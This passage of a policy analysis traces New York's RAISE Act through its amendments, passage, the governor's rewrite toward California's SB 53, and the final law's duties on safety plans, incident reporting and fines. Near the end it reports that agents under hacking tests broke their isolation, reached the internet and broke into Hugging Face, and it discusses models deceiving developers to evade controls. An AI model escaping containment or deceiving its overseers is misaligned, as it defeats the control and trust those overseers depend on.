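Below that figure the May version was harsher. A developer that had spent just over $100 million, the minimum for the bill to apply, faced a first fine of about $5 million under the March version and up to $10 million under the May version. Above that figure the May version was gentler, by a margin that grew with spending. A company that had spent $2 billion could have been fined $100 million under the March version. Bores did not seem to think the amounts mattered much. He told Labenz that the fines were in the eight figures and that companies would decide about risks to the whole of society separately.

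The same amendment made the bill stricter in one respect. The March text required developers to test whether a model could be misused, modified or combined with other software in ways that would lead to critical harm. In May Bores added tests of whether running the model with more computing power would raise the risk and whether the model could evade the control of its developer or user. The March text already treated autonomous behaviour and escaped model weights as incidents to report, but did not require developers to test for loss of control in advance. The legislature kept this addition in June.

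#### The June amendments

Bores told Labenz that outside audits were "really core to the bill" and whistleblower protections "extremely core". Both were gone by 9 June, three days before the vote. The June print of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) also lacks the requirement that companies write a safety plan before they start training their first frontier model, and it has no clause allowing a court to look past a corporate structure set up to escape liability. In the memo, Bores had listed four things that laboratories needed to do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The legislature passed the requirements for a safety plan and for disclosure.

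The audit clause had practical weaknesses that may have made it easier to give up. Labenz worried about who would do the audits. He said the nonprofits that test frontier models depend on the companies for access and are careful not to offend them. Bores conceded that companies might capture their auditors. He compared the audits to SOC 2, the security review that large technology companies already require of their suppliers, and said the state would watch for problems. The whistleblower clause was also weak, because it capped the penalty at $10,000 per employee. Bores said he would have liked far more, but this was the standard figure in New York law and an earlier attempt to raise it in another field had failed.

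The ban on releasing dangerous models survived, and MultiState had thought it important enough to add to Bores's list of four duties. Labenz suggested softening the bill by requiring a plan and relaxing the standard for unreasonable risk. Bores refused, saying that a company whose own tests showed that a product would kill people had to act on the results, and that the bill was already the compromise version.

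The June amendment narrowed the ban without changing its wording, by redefining the critical harm on which it relies. Suppose someone uses a model's advice to make a pathogen and kills a hundred people. Under the March text, the harm counted against the developer if the developer's activities had made the attack "substantially easier or more likely". Under the June text, the state had to show three things: that the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the attack, that the attack was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and that a different design or better safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The June text also counted a model's own crimes only if it acted with "no meaningful human intervention", where the March text had said "limited".

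Industry wanted changes of this kind, but its letters that week came too late to have produced them. The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) is dated 9 June and opposes the May text, which Bores replaced the same day. On 10 June, AI Alliance (2025), speaking for open-source developers, wrote to the legislature's leaders that the bill would undermine New York's position as a hub for AI. If companies obtained the June cuts, they did so earlier, through the edits they had been sending Bores since the previous summer. It is also possible that legislative leaders or their staff asked for a shorter bill in return for a vote.

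### What the groups did

Encode's part in the California bills is much better documented than its part in New York. Industry wanted to remove a clause on internal use of AI models from SB 53, and in her interview with 80,000 Hours, Revanur credited the clause's survival mainly to Encode's hard bargaining. Companies often run their most capable models internally before releasing them, so the clause covers a danger that a law on public releases would miss. Revanur offered no comparable example from New York.

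Bores's bill covered internal use from the day he published it. When Labenz assumed that it did not, Bores pointed out that the bill defines "deploy" as using a model as well as making it available to others. (Testing and development are exempt.) At that point SB 53 contained only whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. The clause on internal use, which Encode had to defend in California, was therefore in New York's bill before the public campaign for that bill began. Bores may have thought of it himself, or someone at one of the groups may have suggested it during the roughly eight months when the draft was private.

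Calvin is the most direct link between the two states. Revanur described him as the lawyer who closely reviews every bill that Encode considers. But "worked on" could mean anything from supplying clauses to collecting signatures for a letter, and Bores's own accounts don't make clear which. He talked to Tech Brew and Labenz at length about the laboratories' edits, and he mentioned academics, startups and "a lot of people in the state", but he didn't name an advocacy group as a drafter. He had a reason to tell it that way, since a bill that developers had marked up sounded moderate, while one written with the sponsors of SB 1047 would have invited the attacks that sank SB 1047.

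The May addition on models that evade control is the part of the New York text most likely to reflect the groups' influence. Companies were sending edits at the time, but their lawyers would have had little reason to ask for another test, and people who worry about loss of control would have wanted this one. However, Bores shares that worry, and researchers outside the groups could have suggested the clause, so it is only a reason to suspect the groups' influence.

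The loss of the audit requirement is evidence of how much influence the groups had over the text. Revanur said that Encode regarded outside audits as central to SB 53 and had to give them up in negotiations. The New York bill lost its audit requirement in June, along with whistleblower protection, which Bores had described as the one part of the bill that everyone agreed on. Groups with strong influence over the drafting would presumably have fought hardest for these two clauses, so either the groups lacked that influence or they accepted the loss to get the bill to a vote.

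### Would Bores have written it without them?

Bores would very probably have introduced a recognisable version of the bill without the AI safety groups' work in New York. A fair estimate is about a 90% chance. He had a draft by the late summer of 2024, and he could explain its definitions clause by clause for an hour and a half to a well-informed interviewer who was trying to find fault with them. He had the public text of California's SB 1047 to work from, along with a year of published criticism. According to Pluribus News, legislators in Illinois and Massachusetts introduced frontier-model bills in the same session, so New York was not the only state to take up the idea after California.

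The remaining doubt is mostly about details. Without the safety groups, the bill might have lacked the loss-of-control test, and Bores might have conceded more if he had heard only from companies. The release ban was the clause most vulnerable to that pressure. But Bores defended it to Labenz when given an easy chance to back away. Labenz does not lobby for the safety movement, so Bores was not telling his allies what they wanted to hear.

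The estimate falls sharply if we also assume the groups were absent from California in 2024. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, rallied labour unions and Hollywood actors behind it, and helped to turn it into a national argument. Bores took his thresholds from that bill and his list of things to avoid from the argument. Without them, he would still have had his degree and his fear of a 10% chance of catastrophe. He was also following the subject closely, and told Labenz that he had enjoyed listening to guests from all over the AI field on Labenz's show. He might have written a bill anyway, but it would have been a first attempt. With no record of which clauses companies would fight and which they could accept, he would have had to find out in Albany.

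## How the bill passed and what else New York enacted on AI

Bores needed the legislature's leaders to put the RAISE Act to a vote, and groups representing some of the largest technology companies had asked them to drop it. On 12 June 2025, the last scheduled day of the session, the Senate passed it 58 to 1 and the Assembly passed it 119 to 22.

The Senate dealt with the bill in a few minutes. According to the transcript in New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), the Rules Committee sent it to the floor that afternoon in a batch of about ninety, along with tax exemptions and widows' pension applications. Senators had other bills laid aside for debate that day, but not this one. It passed 58 to 1, as did the three bills just before it, all on property tax exemptions in Nassau County. Jeremy Cooney, a Rochester Democrat, cast the only vote against the RAISE Act and gave no reason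 on the floor.

Gounardes was the only senator who spoke about the bill. He said he was talking about the most expensive systems under development, not chatbots, and he named chemical and biological weapons as the danger. He went further than the bill by telling colleagues that companies needed government help with a plan to shut their systems down, although Bores had removed the shutdown duty before publishing anything. The speech suggests he was more motivated by AI safety than his work on children's safety would indicate, because he had no opponent to answer and could have talked about families, as his press release did that day.

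Passing the Assembly was harder. According to Open States, the bill moved from the Codes Committee to Ways and Means on 11 June, and from there to Rules and the floor the next day. Bores then had to answer hostile questions in the chamber. The bill had 48 sponsors in the Assembly and 17 in the Senate, including two Republican senators, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953*. Sponsoring a bill commits a legislator to very little, but the Republican names suggest that it never became a party fight.

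### The objections put to the leaders

The longest list of objections is in *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, to the majority and minority leaders of both houses. Seven other organisations signed it, including NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and the Software & Information Industry Association, as did one policy analyst. No AI developer signed in its own name.

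The coalition's main argument was that annual audits, and possibly a requirement to get approval before release, would slow an industry that improves its products by releasing and refining them. It expected startups to suffer most and counted more than 2,000 AI startups in New York. But the bill required no approval before release. It left developers to judge whether a model's risk was unreasonable, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). It also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, which MultiState took to mean OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and few others. Startups could still suffer indirectly if one of those companies kept a model out of New York.

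The coalition had a better case on liability. It objected that developers would be liable for what strangers did with their models, which it compared to blaming a car manufacturer for every accident. Gounardes used cars to argue the opposite, asking parents about seatbelts and airbags. The two comparisons are compatible, because manufacturers are not liable for every crash but can be liable for one that a reasonable design would have made survivable. The June amendment moved the bill towards that rule by narrowing the definition of critical harm.

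The coalition raised three other objections. It said that fines tied to spending on computing would punish research. It also asked why the bill exempted Empire AI, the state's university computing project, if large models were dangerous. This is a fair question, since a model's danger does not depend on who trained it, although no university was known to be training a model that large. Finally, the coalition warned that New York would become the country's AI regulator, and MultiState agreed that the bill would set a national standard in practice. The sponsors accepted that federal rules would be better, but Bores told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists."

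The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, wrote to the leaders two days before the vote. Andrews reported that the group argued developers cannot foresee every harmful use, the required safety plans would create "busy work" without clear standards, and companies would withhold advanced models from New York. Bores replied that the bill held companies "to even less than what they promised" the White House and, in 2024, an international summit in Seoul. After the vote, Gounardes (2025) wrote in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others had voluntarily signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. Their signing makes it hard to believe that companies would withhold models from New York, but it also weakens the case that the state's law was needed, because a company already following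 the European code would have less to change.

Unlike the AI Alliance, the coalition may have written early enough to influence two changes to the bill. Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations* quoted its letter in May, in which the coalition criticised the fines and audits in the March text. Bores replaced the fines with flat caps that month and dropped the audits on 9 June. Companies may have asked for the same cuts in private, so the order of events cannot show whose request he acted on. Bores's office gave MultiState a different reason for dropping the whistleblower clause, saying that existing labour law already covered most of it. Bores had strongly defended that clause only a few months before, so the explanation sounds like one found afterwards.

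### Why the leaders allowed a vote

Eric Neyman (2025) gave the most specific explanation in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*. He wrote that the bill had overwhelming support among legislators, but that industry opposition would ordinarily have killed it. Technology companies were spending heavily and implicitly threatening to spend against members who helped the bill, so legislative leaders took a risk for their whole party by scheduling it. In Neyman's account, effective legislators build up enough standing with the leaders to get an occasional exception, and Bores used his on the RAISE Act.

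Neyman was asking readers to give up to $7,000 to Bores's congressional campaign, and a member's dealings with the Speaker leave no public record. But the claim can be checked indirectly, because if Bores had only a few favours to call in, he should have won the bill he cared about most and lost others. In May he told Pluribus News that he hoped to pass two more AI bills that year, one making developers disclose their training data and one requiring a marker in AI-generated media. Neither passed in 2025. The second, the Stop Deep Fakes Act, cleared the Senate on the same day as the RAISE Act and was waiting for an Assembly vote when the session ended, according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature* (2025) by TCAI, a group that campaigns for transparency in AI.

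Both houses let AI bills die that June. TCAI lists two on chatbots and one on legal filings that never reached a Senate vote. The Senate passed a broad bill on algorithmic discrimination and one requiring a notice that AI output may be wrong, but the Assembly voted on neither. The RAISE Act therefore needed the consent of two selective leaders, Andrea Stewart-Cousins in the Senate and Carl Heastie, the Assembly's Speaker. Gounardes's victory over the social media companies may have helped with Stewart-Cousins, since the Senate passed his deepfake bill as well as the RAISE Act. It is a weaker explanation for Heastie's consent, because Bores sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly.

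However, Bores and Gounardes sponsored the deepfake bill too, so their standing cannot be the whole explanation. The RAISE Act also applied to only a handful of companies, most of them based in California, so few New York employers had a reason to call their Assembly member about it. By contrast, the discrimination bill covered any business that used AI to make important decisions about people, and the deepfake bill covered social media platforms as well as the makers of image generators. Bores's June cuts to the RAISE Act probably helped too, since it began moving through its last committees two days later.

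Legislators also felt pressed for time, because congressional Republicans wanted to block state AI laws for a decade. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the Internet and Technology Committee, and more than 50 colleagues wrote to the Speaker of the US House to oppose the block. The proposed block gave legislators a reason to pass some AI law quickly, but that reason applied equally to the bills that failed.

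#### Endorsements

The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill before it passed, according to *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Their support made the danger sound less like science fiction. In his speech, Gounardes cited "leading AI computer scientists" but relied at least as much on an op-ed by the head of Anthropic. An AI company's request for rules may have reassured legislators more than a scientist's warning, because it undercut the claim that the rules were unworkable.

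Labour's support is harder to connect to the vote. In May, Pluribus News reported that unions, youth safety groups and privacy advocates supported the package of AI bills that Gonzalez was promoting, which included the RAISE Act. The clearest union endorsement of the act itself came in November, five months after the vote. In *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, Bores and Spence (2025) compared the act to asbestos inspections and urged Hochul to sign it. Wayne Spence is president of the Public Employees Federation, a union of state workers. Transformer reported the backing of startups and investors in October, also too late to show what persuaded the Assembly.

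Encode's most visible argument to legislators was a comparison with social media. Adam Billen, its vice president of public policy, told Andrews that the act would prevent a repeat of policymakers' failure to regulate social media. Bores and Spence made the same comparison. It suited legislators, who had recently fought social media companies, and it countered the R Street coalition's charge that the bill was premature. Billen could remind legislators of the consequences of waiting to regulate those platforms without having to prove that AI would cause a catastrophe.

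#### The 84% poll

The 84% support figure comes from Beacon Research, whose head, Matthew Shelter, has long polled for the Assembly Democrats' campaign committee. *84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act; Hochul’s Approval Surges* (Shelter, 2025) reported 1,002 online interviews with registered voters between 15 and 20 May, in which 84% supported the act and 8% opposed it. The article appeared on 9 June, three days before the vote. It was marked as sponsored content but did not name the sponsor or include the question wording.

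The article said the bill would require companies to test for risks such as "disruptions to our power grid or automated criminal activity" and add reasonable safeguards if they found serious threats. This description leaves out costs and opposing arguments, so the 84% result is unsurprising if respondents heard something similar. The Petition Site's *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act* used the same two sentences almost word for word. Either the petitioners copied the article, or the poll and the petition came from the same campaign.

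A poll on SB 1047 shows how much wording can matter. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which had faced criticism for earlier polls, wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a sceptic of AI regulation, and included both sides' arguments. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* found 2.5 supporters for each opponent, compared with 10.5 in Shelter's figures. The bills, states and dates differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

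The breakdown by race is also odd. Shelter reported support of 90% among white voters, 97% among Black voters and 79% among Hispanic voters. If these groups made up 60%, 13% and 15% of the sample, which is a guess at New York's electorate, they contributed

0.60 × 90 + 0.13 × 97 + 0.15 × 79 ≈ 78.5 points

The other 12% of respondents would then have supplied only 5.5 points of the total, so fewer than half of them would have supported a bill that every other group overwhelmingly liked. The anomaly would be smaller if the groups made up different proportions of the sample, but the total is still less reliable than a 3.5-point margin of error implies.

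The poll may still have mattered to the leaders. Assembly Democrats already trusted the pollster, and 64% of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who backed the act. Bores had said that AI would not rank near the top in a poll of his own district. Both can be true if voters like the bill when someone describes it but otherwise seldom think about it. In that case, the poll showed the leaders that a yes vote was safe, but not that voters would punish them for letting the bill die.

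#### Passage without the groups

Under baseline 1, Bores keeps his standing with the leaders, his narrow bill and the support of the scientists he could recruit himself. He loses Encode's lobbying, probably some endorsements and possibly the poll. The leaders could then have postponed the bill for a year, as they did with his two others, and heard fewer complaints. A reasonable guess is that it would still have had about a 75% chance of passing in 2025. The main uncertainty is why the leaders allowed the vote, which they have not had to explain.

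### New York's other AI bills

By the time the RAISE Act passed, New York already had laws on the state government's use of AI and on deepfakes, according to Pluribus News. In June 2025 the legislature also passed bills to stop landlords from coordinating rents through software, to update performers' rights over digital replicas of themselves, and to make state agencies list their automated decision tools. The last bill also barred agencies from using those tools to lay off public employees or teachers.

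The table covers the other main proposals of 2025 and 2026. Most of the failed proposals come from TCAI's list, and most of the 2026 bills come from City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms that the rules on chatbots and synthetic media became law in 2025.

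| Measure | Aim | Sponsors | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot rules | Refer users in crisis to help and tell them they are talking to AI | Hochul's budget | Law, 2025 |
| Synthetic performers | Tell viewers when an advertisement uses an artificial performer | Gianaris, on an earlier version | Law, 2025 |
| Chatbots and children | Stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or posing as companions to minors | Gonzalez, Bores | Law, October 2026 |
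| Chatbot toys | Ban sales for five years | Gounardes, Kassay | Passed both houses, 2026 |
| Training data transparency | Make developers disclose what they train on | Gounardes, Bores | Passed both houses, 2026 |
| FAIR News Act | Disclose AI use in news and protect newsroom jobs | Fahy, Rozic | Passed both houses, 2026 |
| New York AI Act | Prevent discrimination by high-risk systems | Gonzalez, Solages | Passed the Senate in 2025, stalled in the Assembly and again in 2026 |
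| Stop Deep Fakes Act | Attach a record of origin to AI-made media | Gounardes, Bores | Passed the Senate only, 2025 |
| Accuracy notice | Warn users that AI output may be wrong | Gonzalez | Passed the Senate only, 2025 |
| Chatbot liability | Make companies pay for harm from misleading answers | Gonzalez | Died in 2025 |
| Chatbots posing as professionals | Make companies liable when a chatbot impersonates, for example, a lawyer | Gonzalez | Died in 2025 |
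| AI in legal filings | Require disclosure and human review | Hoylman-Sigal | Died in 2025 |
| Labels on AI content | Label all of it and ban deceptive political uses | Hochul's budget | Left out of the 2026 budget |

None of these measures deals with catastrophic risk. The New York AI Act comes closest in form, since it would require regular independent audits, but it targets unfair decisions about jobs, schooling and the like. The Senate passed it on the same day as a RAISE Act without audits, so senators had no general objection to auditing AI companies. Whoever wanted the audits out of the RAISE Act was probably in the Assembly or outside the legislature.

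Most of the successful measures had an organised group behind them or addressed a harm that constituents already recognised. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, pushed for the chatbot law. When Hochul signed it, the parents of Adam Raine, a boy who died after a relationship with a chatbot, welcomed it, BKReader reported. Performers, tenants, public employees and journalists each had a bill. The New York AI Act failed twice, even though the chair of the technology committee backed it. After the first failure, Gonzalez held a hearing with six panels on how to adjust it. The hearing covered AI's effect on workplaces, business, industry and government services, according to New York State Senate (2026).

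### Whether colleagues left the subject to Bores

The record suggests that under baseline 2, New York would still have passed laws on chatbots, actors and state agencies but none on frontier models in 2025. A substitute sponsor would have had to take an interest in a danger that no constituent had experienced, then get a vote in both houses while each was letting other AI bills die. The chance of this happening by June 2025 was probably below 10%.

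However, the lack of similar bills from other legislators is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bores's bill may be the reason they didn't write any. Gonzalez's package covered discrimination, jobs, deceptive chatbots and catastrophic harm, and the RAISE Act, which she co-sponsored in the Senate, was its bill on catastrophic harm. She therefore had no reason to write a rival bill, and neither did the members who added their names to Bores's version. The period before his bill is also weak evidence, because his colleagues had almost no time to introduce one first. California's legislature was debating SB 1047 in 2024, and Bores was circulating his draft by that August.

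A later bill shows that Bores was not the only legislator interested in catastrophic risk. Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright, the two lead sponsors, have introduced the RAISE Act 2.0, which was before the Senate Rules Committee in November 2026. BKReader reported that it would make large companies report every quarter on how far they have automated AI research, add risk assessments every 90 days and let regulators restrict some computing when serious risks arise. But Gounardes had already spent more than a year on the first act, and the second builds on it. The new bill suggests that he would continue the work without Bores, which is easier than starting it.

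Removing Bores would also have changed the rest of the table, because he sponsored the children's chatbot law, the training data bill and the deepfake bill in the Assembly. Another member could easily have carried the chatbot law, which had national advocates and a governor eager to sign it. The other two are less certain. If Bores had stayed in the Assembly but not feared catastrophe, he could have used his influence in June 2025 to push the deepfake bill, which was one Assembly vote short of passage when time ran out. In that version of baseline 2, New York might have gained a law on labelling AI-made images instead of the RAISE Act.

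## What the governor's rewrite removed and what the sponsors kept

Hochul sent the legislature her version of the RAISE Act on 9 December 2025, ten days before she signed the bill. People who had read it told David Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, that she had replaced the whole text with language very close to SB 53. City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025), which drew on a copy of the draft, gave the same account.

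The sponsors had meant to go further than California, and three people familiar with the talks told City & State that legislative leaders would not accept a plain copy. They expected a veto if Hochul refused to move. Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, quoted a source who described the governor's message as "Take it or leave it." People who leak a governor's draft usually hope to embarrass her into changing it, so their account of her stubbornness should be discounted somewhat. Lapowsky's sources also said that the trade group Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and that Hochul had ignored this. In public, though, Tech:NYC's president was urging New York to match California's framework.

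Hochul made concessions within ten days. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) described the result as California's law with a handful of stronger provisions. Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, also introduced the bill to repeal and replace its original wording, A. 9449, on 6 January 2026 (New York State Assembly, 2026). The replacement draws on California's text. Legislators in both states declared that their own state was leading the world in AI and that the technology could help forecast wildfires.

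### Four texts side by side

The table compares the passed bill (the Senate's print, S. 6953-B) with SB 53, the redline, and the final law, Article 44-B of the General Business Law. The text of SB 53 comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the text of the final law comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The redline column relies on press accounts and assumes that the redline matched SB 53 on any point of substance where those accounts mention no difference.

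| | Passed bill, June 2025 | SB 53 | Governor's redline | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the full duties | Spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| Models distilled from larger ones | Covered if computing cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule | No special rule |
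| Harm the law is aimed at | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Published before release; describes "reasonable protections" and, in detail, the tests | Published; describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | As SB 53 | Published; describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten topics |
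| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours from learning of one or reasonably believing it has happened | 15 days from discovery | 15 days | 72 hours from determining or reasonably believing that one has happened |
| What counts as an incident | Theft, escape, failed controls and similar events that show a higher risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have already hurt someone | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
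| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | Not reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start date | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2026 | Not reported | 1 January 2027 |

Accounts of the redline differ on incident reporting. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that Hochul had dropped the duty to report security incidents, while Dayen's sources described a 15-day deadline for reporting them. Both could be right, because SB 53 keeps a reporting duty but limits it to a much shorter list of events.

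### What New York lost

#### A laboratory with no revenue

Suppose a laboratory raises money from investors, spends $1 billion on computing to train a model far above the 10^26 threshold, and sells nothing. The passed bill would have applied to it in full. Under the final law, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, because it has no revenue. It must report critical safety incidents, must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, and must post a short report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It does not have to write a safety plan, publish any assessment of catastrophic risk or register with the state.

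The law also sets no fine for breaching the duties this laboratory does have. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) correctly reported that incident reporting would apply to big and small models alike. But the attorney general can seek penalties only from a large frontier developer, so a smaller one that hid an incident would face no fine under this law. California's law has the same gap.

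The revenue test also lags, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that first earned $500 million in 2028 would take on the full duties in 2029. MultiState concluded that both versions cover the most advanced developers, which is a fair description of today's market. The companies best known for frontier models earn far more than $500 million, and a laboratory has to count its parent company's revenue. The test could miss independent laboratories that have not started selling, including some in China. A laboratory that kept its best model for its own research, where outsiders would know least about it, would be more likely than most to have little revenue.

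#### A model that fails its maker's own tests

Suppose a large developer's tests show that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen and its safeguards keep failing. Under the bill the legislature passed, releasing the model would have been illegal if a court agreed the risk was unreasonable. The attorney general could have asked for a court order to stop the release and a fine of up to $10 million.

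Under the final law, the company has to publish a summary of its assessment and the results by the day of release. It can then release the model, unless its own safety plan forbids that. If the plan promises not to release a model with this ability, releasing it breaks that promise, and the company can be fined up to $1 million. If the plan promises only that senior staff will consider the results, the company complies as long as they do. The company can also change the plan, and it has thirty days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. On a literal reading, it could relax its rule, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later.

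The ban was one twenty-word sentence in a bill mostly about documents. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the passed text, called the bill "centrally a transparency bill". On that view, Hochul changed less than the amount of deleted text suggested. But she also removed a separate clause that required developers to put in place "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk. Those two provisions would have given New York its own standard of acceptable danger, but the state instead enforces whatever standard each company has written for itself.

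The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* reasonably objected that the bill gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. A court would have had the last word, but a company planning a release would still have had to guess what the attorney general and then a judge would think. The American Enterprise Institute report on state frontier laws argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against detailed rules, but the ban didn't prescribe any. It was vague, as Hochul complained, because it left the developer free to choose any tests and safeguards that worked.

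#### An incident that hurts nobody

The final law kept the passed bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but took its definition of an incident from California's law, and the definition matters more. Under the passed bill, if a foreign government copied a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the developer would have had to tell the state if the theft showed a higher risk of critical harm. Under the final law, the theft is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. By then a report would do little to prevent the injury, and nobody could recall the stolen copy.

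The California rule requires disclosure only after harm has occurred, as Lapowsky and City & State both described it, except in one case. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt. This does not apply if the model did so in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

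An event in July 2026 shows how much this exception matters. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet together and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

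If Hochul had signed the passed bill unchanged, it would have been in force by then. Assuming the research model was above the training threshold and the law applied to it, OpenAI would very probably have had to report within 72 hours, because the bill listed both autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and the critical failure of technical controls. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, so under the wording that California and New York now share, the duty to report depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely did something it had not foreseen. A company's lawyers could argue either side, and the company makes the initial judgement.

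#### Distilled models

The passed bill had a clause for models trained on the output of larger ones, and a source complained to Lapowsky that by dropping it Hochul had "let China off the hook". The clause was weaker than that complaint assumes. It made a distilled model count as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, but every duty in the bill fell on large developers, who had to have spent more than $100 million in total. A company that did nothing but distil models at $6 million each would have crossed that line with its seventeenth:

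$100 million ÷ $6 million ≈ 16.7

The clause would have mattered more for companies already over $100 million. They often sell smaller, cheaper versions of their best models, and the passed bill would have applied the release ban and testing duties to those versions too. Under the final law, a small distilled model that used fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is.

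#### Enforcement

Hochul's rewrite, together with the $3 million repeat fine that the sponsors later won, left the two maximum fines at a tenth of what the legislature had approved. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine fell from 0.15% of revenue to 0.015%. Neither fine would determine whether such a company released a product. The passed bill also allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction, but the final law's section on violations provides only for fines. That change is probably more important, because a judge who can halt a release can threaten all the revenue from it.

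The attorney general also lost the right to read the safety plans almost in full. The passed bill let companies black out trade secrets in the published copy but required them to show the state nearly everything on request. The final law requires companies to keep the unredacted text for five years but gives nobody in government an express right to see it, although the new office could require companies to submit their plans.

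### What the California text added

The rewrite also strengthened parts of the bill. It lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to just over 50, and the definition of catastrophic risk now explicitly includes cyberattacks and models that evade control. Developers below the revenue line now have some duties, though they face no penalties for violating them. The final law requires large developers to comply with their plans, whereas the bill the legislature passed required them to "implement" one.

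Dropping the test based on computing costs will bring in more models as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a developer uses 1.5 × 10^26 operations and each 10^18 operations costs $0.50. The training run then costs

(1.5 × 10^26 ÷ 10^18) × $0.50 = $75 million

The passed bill would not have counted this as a frontier model, because the run cost less than $100 million, but the final law does. The final law also counts the computing a developer uses to refine a model after the original training run, whereas the passed bill considered only the cost of the final run.

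Under the final law, the state learns more about unreleased models than it would have under the passed bill, but has less power over them. The passed bill treated a company's own use of a model as deployment, so the release ban applied to it. The final law defines deployment as giving the model to someone else. In exchange, the company's safety plan must explain how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the company must send the state a summary of its assessments every three months.

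The final text also exempts critical safety incident reports from New York's public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) pointed out. The exemption matches one in SB 53 and was not in the bill the legislature passed. Californian legislators justified theirs by saying that publicity could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident, which is plausible for a report on an unfixed security hole. But the exemption also prevents outsiders from telling whether the state acted on a warning. The new office will publish anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2028.

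The exemption for internal-use assessments may contain a drafting mistake. It refers to section 1421 of the article, but the duty to send the assessments is in section 1422. The corresponding reference in California's law is correct, so somebody seems to have copied the sentence without noticing that the duty had moved. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature meant it, since the law elsewhere requires the office to keep these summaries secure.

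### What the sponsors won back

The 72-hour deadline is the clearest gain, and the sponsors' wording for when it starts was restored with it. In the final law, as in the passed bill, the 72 hours begin when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If a company first has good reason to suspect an incident on 1 March and confirms it on 21 March, its New York report is due by 4 March. California allows 15 days from discovering the incident. A company could take discovery to mean confirmation, which would make its report due on 5 April. Even if discovery means the first well-founded suspicion, the report is not due until 16 March. Both states require developers to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the shorter deadline matters for less urgent cases.

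New York's plan requirement differs from California's by a few words. California asks large developers to describe how they approach ten topics, such as setting danger thresholds and securing model weights. New York asks them to describe in detail how they handle the same ten. A statement of principles could satisfy California's law, but New York's attorney general could argue that it does not comply with New York's. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* noted that the sponsors did not recover the requirement to publish the plan before releasing a model.

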